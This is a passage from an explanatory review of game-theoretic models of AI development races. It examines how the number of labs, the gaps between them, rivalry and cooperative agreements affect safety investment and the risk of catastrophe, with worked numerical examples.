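This can be worse for safety than it sounds. In an invented example, two firms have 60 chips each and use half of them for safety, so each uses 30. If six firms share the same 120 chips and put 30 percent toward safety, each uses only six chips for it. The total number of chips working on speed rises from 60 to 84, although each firm has fewer of them. The winner will have done a fifth as much safety work as the winner of the two-firm race, partly because it chose a smaller share and partly because it is a smaller firm. In Gan's model,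 by contrast, a new lab takes no computing power away from the other labs' safety research.

A fixed pool of computing power describes what might happen if a government broke up a large lab, or if a new lab could get chips only by outbidding existing ones. The assumption that each lab brings its own computing power is closer to the case where a new investor or government pays for additional chips. Real entry may be a mixture, since an entrant can bring new money and still compete for scarce hardware. Both the number of labs and each lab's resources would then change.

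Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses above a critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources may improve safety because, as UChicago Harris explains, a developer can do more safety work while also developing faster. With many firms, extra resources have the opposite effect on risk. A new lab that brings its own chips may therefore be more or less dangerous than one that takes chips from the others, depending on how many labs are already in the race.

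### Racing for something not worth having

The reason firms race also changes at the critical number. Below it, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above it firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. According to UChicago Harris's account, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well race and hope to win.

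As an invented example, suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that achieves it if all goes well, and every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, including firms that stayed out. If the chance of catastrophe is 60 percent, even the winner expects 40 − 60 = −20, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if four other firms are racing anyway, a firm that stays out expects −60. If it joins and has a one in five chance of winning, it expects −60 + 40/5 = −52. Joining is better even if it raises the chance of catastrophe to 65 percent, since the firm then expects −65 + 35/5 = −58.

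*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a stronger version of this argument. It argues that the risk of catastrophe enters every player's payoff and so cancels out of the decision about when to deploy AGI, which means a larger catastrophe deters no one. In the example, the loss of 60 also cancels if joining leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged, because the firm faces the same risk whether or not it joins. If joining raises the chance, part of the expected loss depends on the firm's choice, and a large enough catastrophe would deter it from joining.

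The main disagreement is therefore about how much one lab's choice affects the total danger. When two firms race, each creates much of the danger, which is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that a high enough risk stops two firms from racing. In Gan's main scenario, each of n labs contributes 1/n of the hazard, so the catastrophe comes closer to cancelling out of each lab's decision as more labs join. This doesn't happen if each lab adds a fixed amount of hazard instead.

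### Teams that copy what works

Each lab in these models chooses its best response to the others. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead simulates a population of 100 teams that tend to copy whichever behaviour earns more. The teams race in groups of n. A safe team pays for precautions and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe team takes no precautions and moves at a higher speed, s. The teams are otherwise identical, so any unsafe team beats all the safe ones. But an unsafe team also has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

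In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than anything the teams earn along the way. The teams as a group then earn more by being safe if p, the probability that an unsafe team suffers a disaster, is above 1 − 1/s, where s is the speed of unsafe teams relative to safe ones. This threshold is the same however many teams there are. If unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast, it is 33 percent.

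The number of teams does affect whether safe behaviour spreads. A safe team gets a share of the prize only if every team in its group is safe, and its share is then 1/n. An unsafe team gets the whole prize if it is the only unsafe one, half if there are two, and so on down to 1/n. Han and colleagues add up these shares over all the possible mixtures of safe and unsafe teams. An unsafe team also finishes sooner, so it earns s times as much per round, but keeps it only with probability 1 − p. Safe behaviour has the advantage if

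1/n > (1 − p)s(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n).

If s is 1.5, teams learn to be safe only when p, the risk of disaster, is above 78 percent for two teams or above 94 percent for five. Between 33 percent and these levels, which Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, teams drift into unsafe behaviour even though they would all earn more by being safe. At a risk of 85 percent, for example, two teams learn to be safe but five do not. According to Han and colleagues, this is because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins.

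This result depends on the assumption that a safe team can win only if all its rivals are safe too. That is a strong assumption, because it means that in this model a single unsafe team is certain to beat any number of safe ones, however small its advantage in speed. The result does not depend on teams sharing the disaster. In the basic model, an unsafe team harms only itself, and in short races the dilemma zone is the same if its rivals suffer as well. The 1/n share of the hazard, which is so important for Gan, therefore does not affect this result.

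Extra teams have a different effect in a long race, where income along the way matters more than the final prize. The teams share a market of fixed size, but every safe team pays the full cost of its own precautions, so safety uses up more of the group's income as teams join. Suppose the market is worth 6 a round, safety costs each team 1, and nobody detects unsafe behaviour. The teams as a group then earn more by being safe only if the risk of disaster is above 33 percent for two teams and above 83 percent for five (own calculation). Han and colleagues find that the dilemma is reversed in long races, where teams learn to be safe when they would earn more by taking risks. The range of conditions in which this happens also widens as teams join. However, they measure welfare by the teams' average income, which leaves out any harm to the rest of the world.

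### Do more rivals discourage effort?

An objection to all of this is that competitors may try less hard when they have many rivals, because each has little chance of winning. A simple lottery contest shows the effect. Each competitor buys tickets for a prize worth V, and its chance of winning is its share of all the tickets. If the others spend S in total and it spends x, it expects to make Vx/(x + S) − x. Spending a little more is worthwhile until VS/(x + S)² falls to 1. In equilibrium everyone spends the same amount, so S is (n − 1)x, and each competitor spends

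x = V(n − 1)/n².

With five competitors instead of two, each spends less (0.16V rather than 0.25V), but total spending rises from 0.5V to 0.8V (own calculation). Whether the extra competitors bring powerful AI sooner would depend on how progress happens. If discoveries at one lab soon help the others, total spending sets the pace and the race speeds up. If the date depends on how fast a single lab can go, the smaller effort at each lab may slow the race.

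The lottery is a poor guide to safety decisions because players pay for their tickets whether they win or lose, while in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lab suffers from its own safety cuts only if it wins the race.

Changing only this feature of the lottery reverses the result. Suppose each lab chooses a level of haste, h, between 0 and 1. Its chance of winning is its share of the total haste, and if it wins, h is also the probability that its system causes a disaster. A lab gets 1 if it wins without causing a disaster and 0 otherwise. With n labs, each chooses h = (n − 1)/(2n − 1) in equilibrium, which rises with n. The table compares the two contests (own calculations).

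| Competitors | Spending by each, paid win or lose | Total spending | Haste of each lab, costly only if it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25V | 0.50V | 33% |
| 3 | 0.22V | 0.67V | 40% |
| 5 | 0.16V | 0.80V | 44% |
| 10 | 0.09V | 0.90V | 47% |

Most of the increase in haste comes from the first few rivals, and it can never go above 50 percent in this example.

A real lab faces costs of both kinds, since it pays for chips and researchers long before it knows whether it will win. If haste also costs money in advance, the size of that cost determines whether more labs means more haste. Suppose a lab with haste h pays c times h at the start. Haste in equilibrium is then (n − 1)/(2n − 1 + cn²), where n is the number of labs. Five labs are hastier than two if c is less than a third of the value of the prize, and less hasty if c is more than that (own calculation).

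Building another data centre is likely to have a large upfront cost, so having many rivals could well discourage a lab from doing it. The upfront cost is much smaller when the lab moves chips it already owns from safety research to capability research, because this requires no extra spending. More rivals could therefore lead a lab to raise less money and also spend a smaller share of it on safety.

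## Do more competitors make a reckless one more likely and an agreement harder?

Most of these models assume that labs in the same position make the same choice. Real labs differ in how much risk they will accept, so a larger group is more likely to include one that goes ahead when the others would hold back. Adding labs can therefore also raise the risk even if no existing lab changes its behaviour.

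Suppose each lab has a probability p of being willing to build a dangerous system without adequate safeguards, and each lab's willingness is independent of the others'. The probability that all n labs refuse is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one is willing is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 5 percent, this is about 10 percent for two labs, 23 percent for five and 40 percent for ten (own calculation).

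### When every lab means well

A lab can be reckless by mistake, without being selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone, and each member acts on its own judgement of whether the step would be good for all. Some members judge the step too favourably and others too harshly, but the step happens if even one member thinks it worthwhile. The most optimistic member therefore decides for the whole group, a problem called the unilateralist's curse.

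One of their possible examples comes from the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he concluded that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

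In the mathematical version, a project has a true value V, which is negative if the project is harmful. Each member estimates V with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1, and goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. The table shows how often at least one member goes ahead with a harmful project (own calculations from Bostrom and colleagues' formula).

| True value of the project | 1 member | 2 members | 5 members | 10 members |
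|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 29% | 58% | 82% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 11% | 21% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.3% |

The number of members matters most when the harm is hard to estimate. If the harm is three times the typical error in estimating it, even a group of ten rarely makes the mistake. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that the curse is worse for rare and extreme disasters, because there is little data about them and people who rely on different models reach very different conclusions. He counts future AI among the areas where the curse matters most.

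Members who know about the curse can correct for it by requiring a higher estimate before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if projects are as likely to be good as bad, each of two members should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. Four members who follow this rule go ahead with a project worth −1 in 9 percent of cases, compared with 16 percent for a single member. They are also more likely than a single member to go ahead with a project worth +1 (94 percent against 84), because four independent estimates contain more information than one (own calculations). A majority vote also works well, with five members approving the project worth −1 in only 3 percent of cases, compared with 58 percent if any of them can act alone (own calculation).

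A larger group is therefore more prone to this mistake only if its members can act alone and ignore what the others' restraint implies. But AI developers also expect to profit from going ahead, so a lab may build a system even when it correctly judges that the system would be bad for the world.

More labs also make it more likely that one will take a useful step that the others would not, such as publishing a safety method or exposing a danger. Bostrom and colleagues concede that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in the past. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most colleagues with access to them presumably opposed leaking them. But one lab may be enough to cause a catastrophe, while a safety method helps only if it is good enough and adopted in time.

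### Does a large pool of labs guarantee a reckless one?

Bostrom applied similar reasoning to AI in 2017, writing that if enough teams are close to the state of the art, at least one would probably be willing to develop superintelligent AI without adequate safeguards. This claim depends on closeness as well as the number of teams, since it applies only to teams near the frontier.

The effect of more competitors also depends on how independent the teams' decisions are. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) say in a footnote to *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of their 2016 paper, that real decision-makers are unlikely to have independent information. AI developers may read the same research, hire from the same pool of people and use the same safety tests.

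For example, suppose all labs rely on one safety test. The test works nine times in ten, and no lab then goes ahead with a dangerous system. If it wrongly indicates that a dangerous system is safe, which happens one time in ten, each lab has an even chance of going ahead. Each lab's overall chance of being reckless is still 5 percent, but adding labs has much less effect (own calculations).

| Labs | At least one reckless, independent decisions | At least one reckless, shared test |
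|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |

With a shared test, the risk is at most 10 percent, however many labs there are. But if the test fails, about half of the labs go ahead at the same time, which may be harder to stop than a single reckless lab.

The calculation also assumes that a new lab is as careful as the existing ones, but a lab that would never take the risk adds no danger. However, the labs in the race may be more willing to take risks than people who could have started a lab but didn't. Bostrom and colleagues point out that those who think an initiative is a bad idea may never develop the ability to carry it out. If this applies to AI, p is higher for developers near the frontier than a survey of all AI researchers would suggest.

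A reckless lab that is far behind cannot overtake a careful leader. Suppose there are ten labs, the leader needs six months for safety work, and only two other labs are less than six months behind it. If each lab independently has a 5 percent chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one of these three is reckless is 14 percent. If the other seven catch up to within six months, all ten labs count and the chance rises to 40 percent, even though no new lab has entered the race. If seven new labs instead enter a year behind the leader, the chance stays at 14 percent (own calculations).

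Recklessness can also make a lab faster, so more labs are close enough to catch up with the leader. If a lab that skips precautions moves one and a half times as fast, it can make up a nine-month lag while the leader pauses for six months (own calculation).

All of this assumes that only the first system is dangerous, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. If any lab's system could cause a catastrophe, a reckless lab two years behind is still a threat two years later, unless someone stops it. Bostrom suggests that a leader might use its lead to achieve enough global coordination to prevent the launch of more dangerous systems. If that fails, the risk depends on how many labs ever reach the dangerous level, and a large gap between them only delays the danger.

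### Why agreements are harder with more parties

Careful labs could try to agree that nobody will go ahead too soon, but Bostrom expects this to be harder with more competitors. If an agreement takes effect only when everyone signs, any one party can block it, so the formula for the chance of a reckless lab also gives the chance that the agreement fails. If each party has a 5 percent chance of refusing, an agreement fails about 10 percent of the time with two parties and 40 percent with ten. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and give the vetoes of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council as an example.

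Even after everyone has agreed, each party may be tempted to cheat. Economists have studied this in markets where firms keep prices high without a formal contract. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, start with n identical firms that sell the same product. If all of them keep to the high price, they make a total profit of π in each period and each gets π/n. The discount factor δ is the value today of one euro in the next period, so a firm that always cooperates expects

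(π/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = π/(n(1 − δ)).

A firm that charges slightly less takes the whole market and earns π, but only once. The others then cut their prices to cost for good, and nobody makes a profit again. Cheating does not pay as long as

π/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ π, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

For cooperation to last, the discount factor has to be at least 0.5 with two firms, 0.67 with three, 0.8 with five and 0.9 with ten. With more firms, each has a smaller share to lose if cooperation ends and more customers to gain by cheating.

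These conditions are fairly easy to meet if firms notice cheating quickly. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, cheating pays only if it goes unpunished for more than 14 years when there are two firms, or about two years when there are ten (own calculations). Ivaldi and colleagues say that a large group may also struggle to agree on a common price, but that there is little economic research on this.

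### How a safety agreement differs from a price agreement

The temptation to cheat on a safety agreement also grows with the number of labs. In an evenly matched race among n labs, each has a 1/n chance of winning if all are careful, but a lab that hurries alone may be almost certain to win. Hurrying would then roughly double its chance in a race between two labs and raise it about fivefold in a race among five.

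The threat of future punishment deters firms from cheating on price better than it deters labs from breaking a safety agreement, because a lab may win a lasting advantage before anyone can respond. Ivaldi and colleagues consider a market in which a major innovation may wipe out the existing firms' business. If this has a 20 percent chance of happening in each period, the discount factor two firms need to sustain collusion rises from 0.5 to 0.63. Five firms can't sustain it at all, however much they value the future (own calculation from their model). An agreement may be even harder to sustain in an AI race, because breaking it could bring the breakthrough closer.

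A smaller gap between competitors could make an agreement easier to reach, even though in Armstrong and colleagues' model it makes a race without an agreement more dangerous. Ivaldi and colleagues find that collusion is easier between similar firms, because a firm with lower costs has less to fear from a price war. Suppose customers will pay up to 10, one firm has costs of 4 and the other has costs of 5. If they split the market equally, the discount factor needed to sustain collusion is 0.6, compared with 0.5 if their costs were equal (own calculation). Similarly, an AI developer with a large lead may see little reason to sign an agreement, because it expects to win without one.

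The threat of entry can weaken an agreement before any new competitor arrives. In one version of Ivaldi and colleagues' model, an outsider may enter in any future period and eliminate that period's profits. If the chance of entry is 50 percent each period, the minimum discount factor two firms need to sustain an agreement rises from 0.5 to 0.67, the same increase as from adding a permanent third firm (own calculation).

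### Laboratory markets with two to five firms

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, tested how the number of firms affects collusion in laboratory markets. They reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones with two, three, four and five firms under a common design. The experiments used Cournot markets, in which each firm decides how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Firms in these markets collude by producing less than they would in equilibrium.

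Equilibrium output rises with the number of firms. If the price is 100 minus total output and production costs nothing, two firms produce a total of 67 in equilibrium and five produce 83, while joint profit is highest at 50 in both cases (own calculation). A larger group would therefore produce more even if it were no worse at cooperating. To tell whether larger groups also cooperate less, one has to compare each group's output with the equilibrium for its own size.

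Huck and colleagues found some collusion in groups of two firms. Groups of three tended to produce the equilibrium amount. Groups of four or five never colluded, and typically produced that amount or more.

Later experiments also mostly found more collusion with fewer firms. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reports that Roux and Thöni replicated the difference between two and four firms in markets without punishment. When firms could not communicate, Fonseca and colleagues found more collusion with four firms than with six, and more with two than with four. Waichman and colleagues, also without communication, found more collusion with two firms than with three, but the difference was not significant among the managers in their study.

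Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 periods to test whether larger groups just need more time to learn to cooperate. Pairs of firms slowly became more collusive, but no group of four became permanently collusive, and their average output stayed above the equilibrium level throughout.

These experiments are good evidence that unspoken cooperation breaks down somewhere between two and four competitors. They are weaker evidence about safety agreements, because labs or governments could negotiate those openly, write them down and enforce them, and because the players in the experiments had no shared catastrophe to avoid.

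### Can many parties keep an agreement, and can two fail?

Larger groups have sometimes paused risky research. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. Bostrom and colleagues report that the moratorium held until a conference in February 1975 produced broad agreement on guidelines. The pause may have been easier to keep because it was short and the participants belonged to one profession in one country.

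Monitoring helps because it shortens the time in which a cheater can profit. In the price model, an agreement among ten firms that notice cheating within a month is much more stable than one between two firms that take 15 years to notice it. For monitoring to help in AI, it would have to detect cheating in much less time than a lab needs to gain a decisive lead.

A government can also impose a rule without every lab's consent. In Gan's model, extra labs do not make delay harder if a common rule slows them all down. Armstrong argues that institutions already restrain people who would otherwise act alone, and that international negotiations make countries share information and their views of the benefits. But he notes that governments rarely regulate new technologies in advance, and rarely do it well when they try.

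National rules do not solve the problem between countries. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone follows national law, the country with the most favourable view of a risky project is the most likely to allow it. Twenty labs may therefore count as two parties to an agreement if they are in two countries with effective regulation, but as ten if they are spread across ten such countries.

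Two parties may still fail to agree if they are hostile enough. In the earlier example of two labs competing for a prize of 100, a lab that hurries alone expects 70 when the chance of disaster is 30 percent. With n labs and an enmity of e, each lab expects 100(1 − e(1 − 1/n)) if everyone is careful. Two bitter rivals with an enmity of 1 expect only 50 each, so both are tempted to hurry. Ten labs with an enmity of 0.3 expect 73 each, so none gains by breaking an agreement to be careful (own calculations). If enmity is no higher than the chance of disaster, such an agreement can hold with any number of labs, though each must still trust the others to be careful.

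## With only two competitors, how does the gap between them affect safety?

Several theorists have modelled races with exactly two competitors and varied the gap between them, so changes in danger cannot come from the number of competitors. A smaller gap makes the race more dangerous in some of these models and safer in others.

### A lead as time to spend

A developer with a small lead can't pause for safety work without being overtaken. In Bostrom's example, the work takes six months and comes late in development. A leader that is a year ahead can finish it and still be in front, but one that is only three months ahead is caught halfway through and ends up three months behind. Starting earlier may not prevent this, because the right control method may depend on the details of the nearly finished system.

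A small lead also rules out safety measures that reduce performance. Suppose the leader uses its own AI for research, and a safe version of that AI lets it progress at three quarters of its rival's speed. A 12-month lead would then last four years, but a three-month lead would last one year (own calculation). Bostrom thinks the leader may need to accept slower progress only temporarily, because it can use the time to look for safe methods that reduce performance less.

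A large lead makes a pause possible, but the leader may still prefer to keep the lead. Bostrom's argument also depends on the rival continuing at full speed and not pausing for its own safety work when it takes the lead.

### Two firms that can slow down for each other

Fudenberg and Koh's model starts from a September 2026 proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to "pace" AI development so that safety research can catch up. Each firm's speed can range from zero (pausing) to one (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g below one.

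There is no danger while both firms are below the capability threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk continues during a pause until safety catches up. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and there is no prize for finishing first.

In what Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind always races. The leader races to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up. If the threshold catches up first, the leader moves forward with it while the rival closes the gap. Once the firms are level, they race if they are below the threshold, move with it if they are on it, and pause if they are above it. But if they are so far above it that waiting would cost too much profit and expose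 them to the danger for too long, they keep racing. A leader that is too far above the threshold also keeps racing.

Whether firms pace or race depends on the risk. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which its profit falls with its rival's capability, and λ the risk of disaster per unit of time above the threshold. (If the risk grows with the distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an equivalent constant rate.) When two equally capable firms race instead of following the threshold, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If λ is smaller than this, the extra growth is worth the danger, and the firms cannot sustain pacing.

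A firm that slows down alone gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress keeps reducing its profit. If λ is larger than this, a leader does better by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does, so pacing is an equilibrium and mutual racing is not. When λ is between the two limits, both racing and pacing are equilibria. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

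### Why a large lead can discourage a pause

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, the risk is between the two limits and the leader is on the safety threshold with a small lead. The leader's future profits are worth 0.345 if it races from the start, but 0.340 if it slows down and its rival keeps racing after catching up. The leader therefore slows down only if it expects its rival to slow down too once they are level.

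The size of the lead also matters. The table uses the same growth and discount rates, a constant risk of 0.9, and a rival that catches up and then follows the threshold. The values are for all future profits, with the leader's current profit rate set to 1 (own calculations from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas).

| Gap in capability | Leader's profit as a multiple of its rival's | Value of slowing down | Value of racing |
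|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.400 | 0.345 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.370 | 0.345 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.344 | 0.345 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.337 | 0.345 |

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader slows down if the gap is small and races if it is more than about 0.29. A smaller gap therefore makes the race safer, which is the opposite of what Bostrom's argument suggests. The results differ because Bostrom's leader cares only about being in front, so it can give up six months of a one-year lead without losing anything important. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, every bit of the lead earns money, so a leader with a bigger lead loses more by letting its rival catch up.

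The gap matters in this way only when the risk is between the two limits and the firms expect each other to pace. A leader that expects its rival to race forever also races, whatever the gap. If the risk is above the upper limit, a leader on the threshold slows down however far ahead it is (own calculation).

Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Suppose a firm's new systems become visible, and start to earn money, only after a delay of L. A firm that breaks the pacing pattern can race for that long before its rival notices, gaining a lead of L(1 − g). If the delay is six months and g is 0.5, the lead equals three months of full-speed work (own calculation). The rival can then race as well, but it cannot close the gap.

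When the risk is between the two limits, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers in the table, a cheating firm could end up earning about 2.5 times as much as its rival at the longest delay that works (own calculation). Firms can sustain pacing at any delay if the risk is above the upper limit, and at no delay if it is below the lower one. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to shorten the delay.

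Openness about capabilities helps here because firms can respond to what they learn. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, where each team chooses its safety level only once, the same knowledge can make a close race more dangerous.

### A laggard that gives up or gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to deploy a new military technology. Each state's knowledge grows by chance, so the state that is behind may catch up. In every period, each state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race, but a state that deploys a version it does not yet understand well is more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides.

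Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners near the end of a race. A runner who is far behind gives up. Runners who are neck and neck can hope to win fairly and may not risk being caught cheating. The runner most tempted to take a shortcut is slightly behind and can win only by cheating.

A simplified example uses some of their numbers. A state gets 0 if it wins, −1 if there is a disaster and −e if it loses, where e is the enmity between the two states. The laggard expects to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 30 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise nothing changes. Once it has caught up, it understands the same version better, so deploying carries a 45 percent chance of winning and a 5 percent chance of disaster. It then has a 50 percent chance of winning if it waits. The table shows the state's expected payoff from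 each choice if its rival waits (own calculations).

| Position and choice | Enmity of 0.3 | Enmity of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Behind, waits | −0.30 | −0.60 |
| Behind, deploys | −0.35 | −0.50 |
| Level, waits | −0.15 | −0.30 |
| Level, deploys | −0.125 | −0.20 |

With an enmity of 0.3, the laggard deploys only after it has caught up, so closing the gap raises the danger created by its choice from zero to 5 percent. With an enmity of 0.6, it deploys whether or not it has caught up, so closing the gap lowers that danger from 20 percent to 5 percent. The full model gives the same pattern. Stafford and colleagues find that a close race is safer if enmity is high and the laggard is capable enough to have a real chance. A close race is more dangerous if enmity is moderate or the laggard is too weak to win even by cutting corners.

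A very weak laggard does not deploy early even when enmity is strong. If deploying early gave it a 10 percent chance of winning instead of 30, with the same 20 percent chance of disaster, it would wait at an enmity of 0.6 (own calculation).

A gambling laggard can also make the leader less careful. Since a disaster would harm both states, the leader has a reason to deploy early and win before the laggard can cause one. The leader would not have this reason if each state suffered only from its own mistakes.

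Where the model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues look at the one with the lowest risk of disaster. Their results therefore show how the gap affects states that manage to coordinate on the safest equilibrium, and real rivals may do worse.

### How much a small lead is worth

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to Armstrong and colleagues' model. Each state's score is its capability minus its safety. A state whose score is higher than its rival's by d has a 1/(1 + e^(−md)) chance of winning, where m is the decisiveness of the race. An advantage of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 5 and a 99 percent chance when it is 50 (own calculations).

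The table shows the risk of disaster when both states know the gap and enmity is 0.9 (own calculations from Emery-Xu and colleagues' model).

| Gap in capability | Risk at a decisiveness of 5 | Risk if the better performer always wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 44% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A smaller gap raises the risk in both columns. The effect is weaker when luck matters, because a small cut in safety no longer turns certain defeat into certain victory. Two states with no gap between them each choose a safety of 2/(m × enmity), up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.9, they take no risks if m is below about 2.2 (own calculation).

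In this model, unlike Stafford and colleagues', the laggard makes a single choice and cannot wait until it understands the technology better. A wide gap gives the laggard little to gain from recklessness and lets the leader be safe. The danger arises when the competitors are nearly equal and each fears losing the race because of a small disadvantage.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the space race. The United States had put little priority on launching a satellite quickly, partly because it underestimated Soviet progress. When the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed that it was behind, it hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. In the missile race, the United States reacted to a Soviet lead that did not exist. The Air Force thought that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. When the United States discovered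 the mistake in 1961, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

Both cases suggest that states respond to the gap they believe exists. But they are weak evidence about safety, because they mostly show how fast the two countries worked, not how many precautions they gave up. Emery-Xu and colleagues also chose them to illustrate the model, not to test it.

In the races described so far, only the winner's system could cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's precautions matter, for example because both states run dangerous tests along the way. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions, so both take fewer. If both states' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, they choose only 55 percent as much safety as when only the winner's precautions matter, unless they were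 already at the maximum (own calculation). A large lead also gives less protection. With equal weights, a perfectly safe leader and a laggard with a safety of 0.3 would have a combined safety of 0.65, even if the laggard had no hope of winning.

### Two states that can pause or race

Governments may have to choose between racing and pausing, rather than choosing how much to invest in safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this choice for two states that could develop superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in almost all economically important work. In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses is slower, but safe if it still wins. The harm from a catastrophe can exceed the benefit of a safe victory.

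Suppose a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 0 and a catastrophe −2. If a victory by racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, it is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55 on average. Racing against a rival that pauses therefore makes sense only if it multiplies a state's chance of winning by more than about 1.8. With the low technological uncertainty of Roussel and colleagues' main scenario, a state that is level with its rival raises its chance from 50 to 82 percent by racing alone, a factor of only about 1.6. A laggard has more reason to race because it can roughly triple its chance, from 12 to 38 percent.

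The table shows what happens at different gaps (own calculations from Roussel and colleagues' formulas).

| Leader's chance of winning if both do the same | Equilibrium | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Both pause, or both race | 0% or 15% |
| 73% | Both race | 15% |
| 88% | Leader pauses, laggard races | 5.7% |
| 98% | Leader pauses, laggard races | 1.1% |

Two states that are level can both pause if they trust each other. At a moderate gap, the laggard would race even if the leader paused. Pausing alone would cut the leader's chance of winning from 73 to 38 percent, so it races too. At a larger gap, the leader can pause and still win 62 percent of the time, and the remaining danger is that the laggard overtakes it.

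If the states would trust each other when they are level, the risk first rises and then falls as the gap widens. Otherwise, a wider gap never raises the risk in this example, and large gaps lower it. The pattern also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. If it is more than about 4.2 times as bad as a safe victory is good, a mutual pause is an equilibrium at every gap (own calculation).

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, also find that a middling gap can have a distinct effect, but in their model it helps the two sides avoid a race. The leader offers to share some of its technology if the laggard stays out of the most dangerous part of the race, much as countries with nuclear weapons promised civilian nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to build weapons. If both the prize for winning and the benefits of smaller advances are high, the two sides avoid a race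 only when the gap is neither too large nor too small. If the laggard is too far behind, it poses too little threat for the leader to want a deal. Sharing works better than a series of payments because it keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its promise. A laggard that accepted payments would fall further behind until the leader had no reason to keep paying.

### What two competitors cannot show about number

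In these two-competitor models, a smaller gap can raise or lower risk. It is more dangerous when the leader would have used a larger lead to be careful, but it can be safer when a larger lead would make the laggard desperate or give the leader too much to lose by waiting.

None of these results shows how a third competitor would affect safety. With only two, the gap between them is also the leader's lead over the whole field. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader waits for one rival and then both slow down. With a third firm, the first two would have to decide whether to wait for it too, and whether to trust it to slow down once it caught up. If any one firm refused to slow down, the arrangement might end.

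One cannot simply add another laggard to a two-state result, because the second laggard might change the first one's decision by making it more afraid of losing or less hopeful of winning. In the example based on Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard that gambles has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the first laggard still gambled, and a second with the same odds gambled whenever the first attempt changed nothing, the total risk would be 30 percent (own calculation).

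Roussel and colleagues expect that more states would make a pause harder to sustain. They base this on Armstrong and colleagues' model and leave extending their own model beyond two states for future work.

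## What have experiments and other industries shown about the number of competitors?

Theorists can make extra competitors look dangerous or harmless by changing what they assume about how people respond. Experiments and field studies can show how people and firms actually respond, but few add a competitor without also making the competition closer.

### People racing in pairs

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play the two-company race game in which unsafe moves are one and a half times as fast as safe ones. They recruited 471 people online and paired them at random, and 340 finished. Before each round, players could see how far both companies had got and the rival's last move. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

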